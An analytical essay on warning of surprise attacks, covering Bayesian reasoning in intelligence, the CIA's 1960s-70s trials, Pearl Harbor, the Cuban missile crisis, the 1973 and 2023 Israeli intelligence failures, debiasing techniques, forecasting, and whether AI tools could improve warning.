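In an earlier article, *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967), Zlotnick recommends counting events rather than reports. Several reports of one event make it more certain that the event happened, but they don't make the event more significant. He would also count a series of photographs of the same missile site as a single piece of evidence about whether the site was working, and repeated broadcasts on one propaganda theme as a single broadcast.

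Signs can also depend on each other in a less obvious way. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbor for weeks and then moves troops toward the border. By then, the threats have already ruled out the possibility that the large country means to leave its neighbor alone. The only peaceful explanation left is that it is applying extreme pressure short of war, and a country doing that would move troops too. The troop movement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even though in hindsight it looks like strong evidence of invasion. Russia's build-up in early 2022 looked roughly like this to people who thought Putin was bluffing. The same dependence explains why signs that arrive just before an attack can change so few minds.

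Evidence also loses value as it ages. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick points out that even an analyst who believed them should have given the assurance less weight as time passed, because governments change their minds.

### Hearing nothing

Not finding a sign also has a likelihood ratio, and it is reassuring only to the extent that a search would have found the sign if it were there to find. In the example of the secret program with a prior of 5%, suppose that a search would find suspicious traces 80% of the time if the program existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. Finding nothing then has a ratio of 0.2 divided by 0.9, and the probability falls to about 1%. If the program is so well hidden that the search would find traces only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 4.5%.

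Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976) describes how hard it was to get CIA analysts to count a lack of change as evidence. They received reports of events but hardly ever a report that nothing had changed. As a partial remedy, Schweitzer added an item to the list of evidence when necessary, asking how likely it was under each explanation that *only* these events would occur and be seen.

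### Was the Japanese fleet's silence a warning?

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell combine base rates, dependent sources, silence and the consequences of error in one model. Their four-part model is for an analyst who must decide, at regular intervals during a crisis, whether to alert a leader or wait for more evidence.

| Part of the model | What it works out | In the Pearl Harbor example |
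|---|---|---|
| Crisis definition | Facts that stay fixed during the crisis, such as the adversary's intentions | The Japanese carriers' target, and how urgent their orders are |
| Inference | The present situation, judged from imperfect signals | Where the carriers are now |
| Basic warning | When and where an attack could come | When the carriers could come within range of each target |
| Disutility | The expected cost of alerting now or later | Whether to issue an alert, and for which target |

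Each planned response has a minimum lead time, and an alert that leaves less time than that counts as a miss. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume two days for Oahu and seven for Singapore. An alert can also come too early. Even a correct alert has a cost, another signal may arrive in the next twelve hours, and American commanders in 1941 wanted to put off war until reinforcements had reached the Philippines. The model therefore discounts later costs by 1.5% a day. At every step, the analyst compares the expected cost of alerting now with that of alerting at each later time. If alerting now has the lowest expected cost, she gives the alert. Otherwise, she waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation.

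The model also accounts for dependence by tracking each source's reliability. If an informant turns out to be wrong about something new, the analyst has to reconsider everything that informant reported before.

Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to the ten days before Pearl Harbor. The Japanese carriers went radio silent on November 27, and American listeners took this to mean that the carriers were near Japan. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of hearing nothing in a given half-day at 0.8, whether the carriers were in home waters or in the open ocean, away from any target. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1, so on these figures the silence was no reason to think that the carriers were at home rather than crossing the Pacific.

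The carriers' radio silence made some locations less likely. The chance of silence was 0.5 if they were near a possible target, such as the Philippines or Oahu, and 0.2 if they were in the Mandate Islands, where Japanese radio traffic was normally heavy. As the silence continued, it became more likely that the carriers were in port with orders to attack Manila Bay later, or that they were already on their way to Oahu.

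An attack on Oahu still appeared improbable in Blum and Paté-Cornell's model. The chance that Oahu was the carriers' next target started at 6.2% and rose to 9.5% after diplomacy broke down and a report described Japanese task forces forming. The same two events raised the chance for Manila Bay from 55.3% to 85.5%. By December 6, the day before the attack, there had been ten days of silence, and the modeled chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5%.

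Yet under the model, an Oahu alert was justified on December 2, when the probability was too small to show up on the graph. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that a surprise attack on Oahu would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert, so the threshold for an alert was a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The alert therefore resulted much more from the stakes than from the radio silence.

The relative weights given to an alert and a disaster are also the weakest part of the exercise. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American leaders weighed the two, so they relied on their own sense of history. The model needed about 14,000 probability estimates, most of them supplied by formulas. It cannot detect a mistaken input, so if an analyst starts out convinced that the target is Manila Bay, that conviction will carry through every calculation.

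It also cannot warn of an attack that nobody has listed. The July 1941 Army analysis that supplied the possible Japanese objectives does not mention Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu as a target because of warnings in other reports that Japan might act "unpredictably".

### The CIA's trials

The CIA began testing Bayes' rule in 1967, partly because of experiments at the University of Michigan. Participants gave a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and then judged the evidence as a whole. Zlotnick reports that when their ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favor of war, they typically estimated 2 to 1. This suggested having analysts judge one piece of evidence at a time and a machine multiply the ratios.

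For the first completed test, analysts replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They started with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles to Cuba. One piece of evidence combined several reports that hinted at new Cuban capabilities. In one, a Cuban, possibly Che Guevara, said Cuba would become the buckle in a belt of bases in September, alluding to the NATO bases around the Soviet Union. The analysts gave this evidence a ratio of 1.5 but rated it only 50% reliable, which cut its effect to about 1.2. Small updates like this brought the odds to 3 to 1 against by mid-September, when the real intelligence estimate also judged the missiles unlikely. The odds were even by the end of the first week of October, and American photographs confirmed the missiles about a week later.

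Analysts doubted refugees who claimed to have seen missiles largely because they doubted that Moscow would send any. Giving these reports a low reliability rating would therefore have meant using the conclusion to judge the evidence. Zlotnick proposed that analysts estimate how much more likely such unconfirmed stories were to circulate if missiles were coming than if they weren't, instead of asking whether the refugees were right.

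Another trial took place during a live crisis. In August 1969, some intelligence officers expected the Soviet Union to attack China within a month. *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (Fisk, 1972) describes how six senior analysts started with probabilities of attack ranging from 20% to 85%. Each week they gave a new intuitive estimate and rated a shared list of events, including non-events such as the Soviet Union not calling up reservists. For five of the six, the probability calculated from their ratings stayed below their intuitive estimate. No attack came, so the lower, calculated figures were more accurate.

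From 1974 to 1976, panels of analysts tracked the danger of war in the Middle East, in Vietnam and between the Soviet Union and China. A typical item of evidence counted for little. In Schweitzer's example, Israel's finance minister said that the country's economic situation was one of war and scarcity. An analyst might think such a statement 99% likely if Israel was planning to attack Syria and 80% likely if it wasn't, which would raise the probability of an attack from 10% to 12%. About ten independent items of that strength would bring the probability close to 50%.

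Schweitzer also found some practical problems. An analyst who rates an event as impossible under one explanation sets that explanation's probability to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. When analysts' names appeared beside their trend lines, a few adjusted their ratings to get the result they wanted. The organizers made those lines anonymous and gave the analysts a separate chart for signed hunches.

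All this is weak evidence that the method forecasts better. The 1969 trial and the later panels covered wars that did not happen, so any procedure that tended to predict peace would have scored well. The missiles in Cuba were real, but the people who assigned the ratios in 1967 already knew the outcome. Fisk makes a more modest claim, that the method worked as an accounting system. Before the trial, nobody could tell why the six analysts disagreed. The method showed, for example, that one considered the Soviet premier's visit to Peking irrelevant while another took it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

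The method never spread far. Heuer (1978), in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, recalls that analysts were usually skeptical or hostile at first but came to think the work had been worthwhile. He still expected the method to remain a very small part of political analysis, because most of what matters in foreign policy cannot be quantified.

### Guesses, adaptive enemies and different stakes

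The most common objection is that the likelihood ratios are guesses. This is true, and the result depends on them. In the example of the secret program, three independent signs with a ratio of 3 each gave a probability of 59%. With a ratio of 2, the probability would be 30%, and with a ratio of 4, it would be 77%. The prior matters just as much. Lowering it from 5% to 1% would reduce the 59% to 21%.

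Zlotnick replies that analysts who avoid numbers are also guessing, only less visibly. He recommends running the calculation with several sets of figures to see whether the conclusion holds. When there is little evidence, he thinks an analyst may do best to report how far that evidence has moved the odds and leave the starting odds open. This seems right to me, because the method is better at exposing bad inferences than at producing a probability accurate to two digits.

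A deeper objection is that adversaries adapt. A likelihood ratio describes how attackers have behaved so far, and an attacker who learns which signs the analysts count can avoid them. If the 100 attackers in the earlier example learned to phrase their questions differently, the detector might catch 10 of them instead of 99 among the same million innocent people. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that risk methods built for engineered systems do not generally work for terrorism, because terrorists gather information and compare options before they choose. In a reply to a critic, Brown and Cox (2011) add that asking analysts for attack probabilities may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things they don't. For instance, analysts might rate a harbor as an unlikely target because its defenses look strong, leading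 officials to post guards elsewhere when the attacker has found a gap in those defenses.

This is a serious problem for any fixed estimate of where an attacker will strike. It is less serious for signs an attacker can hardly avoid, such as moving fuel for an army. Hiding can also be a sign, such as when a fleet that normally uses its radios suddenly goes silent.

Finally, the analyst and the leader may disagree about C and L. Suppose an analyst who expects blame for a miss thinks a timely alert does 99 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, while the leader, who would have to pay for a mobilization, thinks it does four times as much. The analyst's threshold is then 1% and the leader's is 20%. At a probability of 10%, the analyst will sound an alarm that the leader considers unjustified, even if they agree about all the evidence. The leader may also worry that a false alarm will weaken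 the response to the next alarm, which raises C further. Blum and Paté-Cornell set this problem aside by assuming that the analyst has adopted the leader's preferences.

An analyst can report the probability and let the leader apply the threshold, but then the probability has to be a number. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* describes an analyst who had written that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week" and later explained that he meant a chance of about 30%. A colleague who had helped him write the report thought the chance was about 80%.

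## Why are warning signs explained away?

An analyst who doubts that an attack is coming reasonably needs stronger evidence to change her mind than one who half expects it, because her prior odds are lower. She becomes biased when she uses the same doubt a second time, to decide what each new sign means. If she reads a troop movement as an exercise because she thinks war is unlikely, she learns nothing from it. If she reads every later sign the same way, her doubt becomes a fixed assumption that no number of signs can change.

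### Israel's "conception" in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on October 6, 1973. Israel's director of military intelligence had given notice of war only at about 4:30 that morning, and he expected it at six in the evening. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, blamed the failure largely on a belief that Israelis called "the conception", which had two premises:

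- Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, and in particular to paralyze the Israeli air force by attacking its main airfields.
- Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

Before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack without aircraft it did not yet have, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2014), Egypt was also thought to be waiting for Scud missiles to use as a deterrent. But in October 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had told his commanders to prepare a limited war with the weapons they already had. Their troops would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, so they did not need to defeat the Israeli air force. Israeli intelligence may have been right about what Egypt needed for the war it had planned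 earlier, but Egypt was no longer planning that war.

The first two beliefs were more dangerous because the army also believed it would have enough warning to call up its reserves in an orderly way. The director of military intelligence had assured it that he would detect preparations for all-out war in time. The army relied on this assurance in planning its defense and had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute assurance.

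In the days before the 1973 war, the Egyptian and Syrian armies massed along the front lines in unprecedented numbers. Israeli analysts explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as a large exercise like earlier ones. An exercise could explain nearly everything they saw, because an army practicing a canal crossing also brings troops, guns and bridging equipment to the bank. It could not easily explain why the Soviet Union decided on October 4 to start flying its advisers' families out of both countries. By October 5, most of the senior analysts working on Egypt and Syria thought war was likely or certain, but the estimate that reached Israel's leaders still gave it a "low probability".

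The assumption also limited the search for evidence. The commission criticized the director for not using additional measures that might have revealed important information. Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, argues that Israel's leaders were misled by their faith in a still-secret "special means of collection", which could warn them only while it was in use.

Some writers think the commission was too harsh. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the conception as the kind of working assumption that everyone has to make. The conception had proved correct in May 1973, when Israel mobilized against an attack that did not come. The Egyptians also hid their purpose well. According to testimony in The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, at least 93%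 of Egypt's officers did not know two days beforehand that they were going to war. Most of the people whom Israel could watch or overhear therefore believed the exercise was real.

This defense is right that analysts can't work without assumptions, but an assumption becomes fixed when nobody has decided what evidence would overturn it. The head of research told the commission that he had reassessed the conception from time to time, but the commission found from his department's documents that the department's assessments had never departed from the conception.

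### Missiles in Cuba: precedent and mirror-imaging

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba. *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a special estimate by American intelligence agencies dated September 19, concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. The agencies thought the Soviet Union would gain considerable military advantage from placing medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Cuba. But they judged a submarine base more likely, and called either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On October 14, an American aircraft photographed the missile sites.

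Sherman Kent, who headed the board responsible for the estimate, defended its reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He and his colleagues had no direct evidence of missiles, so they argued from what they knew about Soviet leaders, who had been cautious in earlier Cold War crises. They reasoned that Moscow must have known how furious the American public was about a Communist government in Cuba. They concluded that Moscow would not send missiles, because doing so would risk an American invasion and the loss of Cuba.

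The first step relies on precedent. This is a sensible way to set prior odds, but it always makes an adversary seem less likely to do something for the first time. The record of precedents can also be incomplete. The historians Matthias Uhl and Vladimir Ivkin later established that the Soviet Union had briefly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959, so Soviet practice was less cautious than Kent's analysts believed.

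The claim that Moscow must have known how the United States would react to missiles in Cuba is mirror-imaging, the same error the French made about Putin in 2022. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, finds no sign that anyone checked the claim. In his view, the analysts modeled a Soviet leader as a Western rational actor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, apparently believed that the United States would not dare to act against the missiles once they were operational, a possibility the analysts had not considered.

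Kent was understandably irritated by critics who told him to see the world through Soviet eyes, since his staff included people who had spent their careers trying to do that. But taking someone else's point of view requires information about what that person believes, and where the analysts had none, they filled the gap with their own beliefs. Kent concluded that they had missed the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake", and that no method could reliably predict a dramatically wrong decision. That is too pessimistic, because although analysts can't foresee every blunder, they can ask what an adversary would have to believe for a reckless act to look safe, and then look for signs that he believes it.

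Kent also explains why nobody revised the estimate in the following weeks. In six months, observers in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information. The CIA's inspector general later connected eight of them to the missiles, and Kent thought that two or three at most should have "stopped the clock". None of these had arrived by September 19. When they did arrive, the board did not reopen the estimate, because its rule was to do so only for firm evidence of a significant change. Kent's colleagues needed a rule like this because they produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, while some ten thousand items of current intelligence went out separately. But the rule screens out weak signs that matter only in combination. In the CIA's 1967 replay of these months, such signs were enough to raise the probability of missiles to 50 percent before the photographs arrived.

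Kent rejected the opposite policy of always reporting the worst case, because readers would stop listening or panic. An analyst can avoid both by reporting a low probability together with the size of the consequences. Smith says American policymakers have increasingly demanded this kind of reporting since at least the mid-1990s.

### The Hamas plan that Israel had read

On October 7, 2023, about 5,500 attackers led by Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, crossed Israel's border fence through 114 breaches, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Israel's domestic security agency, Shin Bet, acknowledged that Israel had obtained versions of the attack plan in 2018 and 2022, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). Israeli officers called the plan "Jericho Wall".

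Israeli officials knew of Hamas's attack plan but did not classify it as a warning. They dismissed it "as aspirational", in the words of a New York Times report that appears in The Week's *Israel reportedly had actual Hamas attack plan a year before Oct. 7*. Testimony to a review panel led by the retired general Roni Numa, described in Ynetnews' *Jericho Wall*, shows that most senior officers regarded the plan as a framework for building up forces. This was a reasonable first guess, because a plan on its own is a soft indicator. Armies write many plans that they never carry out. In 1930, for example, the United States adopted a plan for war with the British Empire that included invading Canada.

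But Hamas also turned its conceptual plan into an operational one and practiced taking over Israeli bases and villages. In the year before the attack, it improved its ability to bombard observation posts and break through the barrier. Each of these steps takes more resources than writing a plan, and is more likely if a group intends to use it. Some of the officers who reviewed the plan that year had not been told that Israel had found the core of it in 2018, so they judged the document alone when they should have considered five years of progress.

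A few junior people in Israeli military intelligence did see that Hamas was preparing to attack. The American research institute IDA quotes an email in which a sergeant in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned senior officers that this was "no longer a plan only on paper". The intelligence officer of the division guarding the Gaza border had told her it was a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. In late September he put off further discussion until after the Sukkot holiday, and Hamas attacked on the festival that immediately follows it.

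*Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, in The Times of Israel, reports several beliefs that military investigators found behind the officers' confidence. The officers thought that the 2021 war had deterred Hamas, that Hamas wanted calm, and that the border fence would stop an invasion. They also thought that intelligence would give early warning of any attack, as had been promised in 1973. They put both Hamas's ability to carry out the plan and its intent to do so close to zero, and each estimate gave them little reason to check the other.

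Israelis who thought that a pragmatic Hamas would not attack had reached the same judgment as a senior member of Hamas. Raed Saad, the commander who developed the attack plan, opposed carrying it out. Ynetnews reports that he expected it to bring severe destruction to Gaza and the collapse of Hamas, and that he lost his post because he disagreed with the group's leaders. Mirror-imaging is therefore too simple an explanation for the Israelis' mistake, which was to treat one side of an argument within Hamas as the view of the whole organization.

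### Five signs in one night

Israeli military intelligence and the southern command received at least five warning signs on the evening and night before Hamas's October 7 attack. They included suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket deployment and the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Military investigators describe in Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* how officers explained each one away, mainly by pointing out that something similar had happened before. Shin Bet saw 45 SIM cards activated and discounted them because about as many had been activated a year earlier.

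Analysts are right to check how often a sign has appeared without an attack, but checking one sign at a time can mislead them. Suppose each of the five signs appears on one quiet night in ten. If the signs are independent, all five will coincide on only one quiet night in 100,000, so seeing them together is very alarming. But if Hamas fears an Israeli strike on one quiet night in 50, and that fear produces all five signs, seeing them together is fairly ordinary.

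Israeli officers had an explanation of the second kind. Leaks from a recent cabinet meeting suggested that Israel was considering killing Hamas leaders, so Hamas had reason to be nervous. Since the officers were relying so heavily on one innocent explanation, it would have been sensible to test it immediately, but the southern command planned additional aerial surveillance for the next day.

The quiet nights may also have included canceled attacks. Evidence gathered during the war indicates that Hamas came close to launching the attack at least twice before, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, and Israeli intelligence did not notice. An analyst who takes a canceled attack as evidence that the preparations were harmless will find similar preparations reassuring the next time.

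Israeli investigators disagree somewhat about how much intelligence was missing. JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* reports that a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman concluded that the surprise did not come from "a lack of information—quite the opposite". But Shin Bet admits that it had a poor network of spies in Gaza, and the military's investigators wrote that "we were deaf and blind" once Hamas began preparing its men on October 6. These findings are compatible, because Israel had ample material for a strategic warning and very little for a tactical one. As at Pearl Harbor, an earlier judgment caused part of the gap. The signals unit had chosen to track senior Hamas leaders and not the lower ranks who would carry out an invasion.

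### How obvious were these attacks?

Anyone who reads about these cases knows how they ended. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of such knowledge. His participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. The effect also appeared when he told participants that a different outcome had occurred. When he asked them to answer as if they did not know the result, they still overestimated the probability they would have given to the outcome they had been told.

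People can't rely on memory to tell them what they once expected. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to forecast how President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow would turn out. Afterward, participants tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Fischhoff also found that people who knew an outcome judged the facts that fitted it to be more relevant, which makes any list of missed signs suspect. Kent's eight reports seem to form a pattern only after someone has removed the other thousand. Inquiries into October 7 quote the sergeant who was right, but nobody has counted the junior officers whose alarms in other years were not followed by an attack. Without that count, we cannot say how much her email should have changed a reader's mind. Similarly, John McCone, the CIA director, expected missiles in Cuba when his analysts did not, but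 one correct dissenter does not show that dissenters are usually correct.

This objection does not apply to some criticisms, because they do not require anyone to have foreseen the attack. The Agranat Commission thought the army's chief of staff should have recommended extensive mobilization by October 5 even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. With two armies ready to strike, a modest probability of war was enough to justify mobilizing. Israeli investigators likewise found that in the years before 2023 no one had properly tried to ask "Where are we wrong?", which would have been a fault even if Hamas had not attacked.

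### Do the remedies work?

Smith concludes that analysts need structured techniques to overcome mental traps, and that knowing about the traps is not enough. The best known technique is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists all the plausible explanations in a table with the evidence, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. She then tries to reject explanations, and favors the one with the least evidence against it. The aim is to stop her from collecting support for her first idea.

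In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the method, ACH, by randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers could calculate. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. In a 2019 experiment with an intelligence scenario, Martha Whitesmith found that ACH did not reduce the proportion of people who showed confirmation bias or whose judgment depended on the order in which they received information.

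These are small experiments on artificial problems, and practiced teams might do better. But practice would not fix another weakness of the method. In 1973 a large Egyptian force on the canal was consistent with both war and an exercise, so an analyst who counted inconsistencies would have learned little from it. She needed a likelihood ratio and a base rate, which the basic form of ACH does not require.

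*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami, found that analysts using ACH were slightly less accurate than a control group, but that simple arithmetic improved accuracy. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and combined several analysts' answers, which cut the average error by 61%. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from person to person, though, so it doesn't correct a fixed assumption that everyone shares.

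Devil's advocacy addresses shared mistakes by giving someone the job of arguing against the prevailing view. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) found that groups using it made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus, although the consensus groups' members were happier. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared assigned advocates with people who really disagreed, and found that the sincere dissenters led their groups to more and better solutions. Israel had a similar experience. In the weeks before October 7, the army set up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. In late September the teams delivered conclusions that largely agreed with the prevailing view, while the army's sincere dissenters held much lower ranks.

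Intelligence forecasts are often good in ordinary times. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would occur from those that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy.

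Forecasting tournaments have shown that people can learn to forecast better. American intelligence sponsored a series of them from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training, which included advice on using base rates, made participants 6 to 11% more accurate than a randomly assigned control group.

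These scores are a poor measure of how well someone forecasts surprise attacks, because such attacks are so rare. Tournament organizers use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so zero is perfect. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of attack every night for 1,000 nights, and the attack comes on the last. If she always says 0%, her average score is 0.001. If she says 0% until the last night and then 10%, which might be enough to justify an alert, her average is 0.0008. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though only the 10% forecast would have given any warning.

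### Assumptions that AI risk work could be making

Several beliefs about AI could absorb evidence in the way the conception did.

Reviewers may explain away warning signs because they believe that attackers lack skill and need a model to supply it. A reviewer who believes this will look for clumsy questions and may take a fluent one as a sign of a legitimate professional. Some companies assume a non-expert attacker when they set thresholds, as Amazon does for cyberattacks. But Magic assumed an expert, and OpenAI's 2025 framework had one biological threshold for helping novices and a higher one for helping experts. Companies have also reported misuse by state-sponsored hackers. So the belief influences some thresholds, but there is little sign that the field as a whole holds it.

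Another assumption is that rival states must follow the leader, so a secret program would start behind and stay behind. The Hoover Institution offers indirect evidence that people think this way. It notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model shocked American policymakers in January 2025, after being visible in open sources for months. The shock suggests that they expected less, but we can't tell from it whether they thought Chinese developers could only imitate.

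The belief that AI has stable, well-understood limits may be more widespread. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, urges policymakers to recognize that AI no longer has the limits of this kind it once had, which suggests that some people still rely on them. Someone who is sure that models can't do a certain task will explain away a report that one has done it as an error or a trick.

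The closest match to 1973 would be a belief that warning will come in time. Developers' frameworks usually tie stronger safeguards to the results of capability tests, much as the Israeli army tied mobilization to an intelligence warning. If the tests miss a capability, the safeguards may not follow. This does not prove that anyone considers the tests infallible. The evidence for all four beliefs is far weaker than the Agranat Commission's, which included the analysts' documents and sworn explanations. Establishing that any of these beliefs is fixed would require internal records of how companies and governments handled contrary evidence.

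### Would AI tools give better warning?

Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the US National Security Agency, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that AI will not eliminate surprise. One reason is that AI cannot analyze data that was never collected. Before the United States discovered the missiles in Cuba, he says, it went 38 days without flying U-2 spy planes over the island because officials disagreed about the danger. Models also learn from the past. Analysts ruled out missiles because Moscow had never done such a thing, and Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

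Brenner's deeper argument is that governments react to each other's expectations, whereas the weather does not react to a forecast. He cites a paradox named after the scholar Michael Handel, in which the riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and the less risky it therefore becomes. Teaching a model about the paradox would not remove it. More humanlike systems would have biases of their own, and if rival systems all agreed, surprise would become more likely.

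An op-ed in The Hill is more hopeful and suggests that AI may help predict surprise attacks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a middle position in an interview for Rozenshtein's *Scaling Laws*. He thinks AI can remove much of the noise and bias in human judgment but can't predict revolutions.

Test results support part of the optimists' case. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores models on questions about events that have not happened yet. In October 2025 it reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. The models had already outperformed ordinary members of the public, and the institute projected from the trend that they would match superforecasters in about November 2026, give or take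 a year. But most of these questions have useful precedents, so the results don't establish how well a model would forecast the first attack of its kind.

Brenner accepts that AI may lengthen warning by hours or days, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* he expects it to improve short-term political forecasting. But he gives this concession too little weight. In his own example of 1973, Israel had nine and a half hours' notice and needed more to mobilize properly. In 2023 Shin Bet sent out an alert at 3:03 a.m. that Hamas might be preparing an attack, less than three and a half hours before the attack began. An extra day's warning could have saved many lives in both cases, even though it would not have ended surprise.

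AI could also help with some of the failures in these cases. Kent's board could not reopen an estimate for every weak report, but a model could recalculate the odds after each of ten thousand items. It could also have compared the 2018 and 2022 versions of the Hamas plan. Military investigators thought an alert would probably have been raised on the night of October 6 if a single authority had had all the information. No one did, partly because officers withheld information to protect their sources. A model would need access to everything, and agencies may be as reluctant to give that access to a machine as to each other.

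Relying on such tools is dangerous when they replace the people who can question their output. Israel National News reports that Numa, whose panel is investigating the Hamas plan, said he was shocked that some Israeli units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and its culture. A transcript preserves a Hamas commander's words, but an analyst still has to judge whether he is describing an exercise. If she asks a model, it may well have been trained to recognize exercises from years of reports by analysts who thought Hamas was deterred.

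## Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Sherman Kent would not report the worst case every time, because he expected his readers to stop listening if he did. When people respond less to warnings because earlier ones proved false, it is called the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable. Roberta Wohlstetter thought it had contributed to the surprise at Pearl Harbor, where false alarms had desensitized officials, according to the Hoover Institution's summary of her book. Researchers have since looked for the effect in laboratories and in places that get many tornado warnings, and have found it in some studies but not in others.

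### What people mean by crying wolf

The boy in the fable lied, but people also accuse honest warners of crying wolf. Some of their warnings were wrong. Others were right, but people acted on them and prevented the harm. Still others gave a date that has not arrived yet, or gave no date at all.

A warning that prevents harm also removes the best evidence that it was right. *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate‐Informed Early Warning*, a review of warning systems for diseases such as dengue, describes how people who see no outbreak after successful prevention doubt that the warning was valid and may ignore the next one. Evidence of the hazard itself can help show that a warning was justified. Before January 1, 2000, programmers found and repaired many systems that would have misread the new date, so the lack of major failures afterward does not show that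 the danger was imaginary. An enemy who calls off an attack seldom leaves such clear evidence.

A warning that gives a future date can't be called a false alarm until that date has passed. If someone predicts in 2026 that an attack is likely by 2030, a 2027 without an attack is only slight evidence against her. If she gives no date, no year without an attack can prove her wrong, and listeners have no fair way to judge her accuracy.

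Most listeners don't draw these distinctions. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 Americans after tornadoes or tornado warnings in their counties and asked what a false alarm was. About 41% described an event that did not happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them thought the forecasters were lying.

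### Israel's alarm in the spring of 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel had reports that Egypt was about to attack. The director of military intelligence thought war was unlikely, but the army prepared for it and, in the usual account, called up reserves at considerable cost. Egypt did not attack. By the time signs of war returned that autumn, the director had been right about the earlier alarm, and Israel's leaders remembered paying for a mobilization they had not needed.

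Egypt itself had also given false alarms. Anwar Sadat called 1971 "the Year of Decision", let it pass without attacking, and kept making threats in 1972. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*, Israeli intelligence had come to see him by 1973 as "a case of crying wolf". The Egyptian army also held repeated exercises, and each one that ended peacefully made the October build-up weaker evidence of war, however much Israelis trusted the people warning them. An attacker can exploit this by rehearsing in the open until the victim stops reacting.

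Historians dispute what happened that spring, including whether Egypt meant to attack then. *The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* argues that Israel called up the reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, not because of the alarm. It also presents the alarm as better founded than the usual account does. Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft reached Egypt in April, which met Israeli intelligence's condition for expecting an Egyptian attack. Israel shared its information with the White House and the CIA and updated its war plans. If this is right, the alarm cost much less than people remember, and the "conception" had already broken down by then, though its defenders say that events that spring proved it correct.

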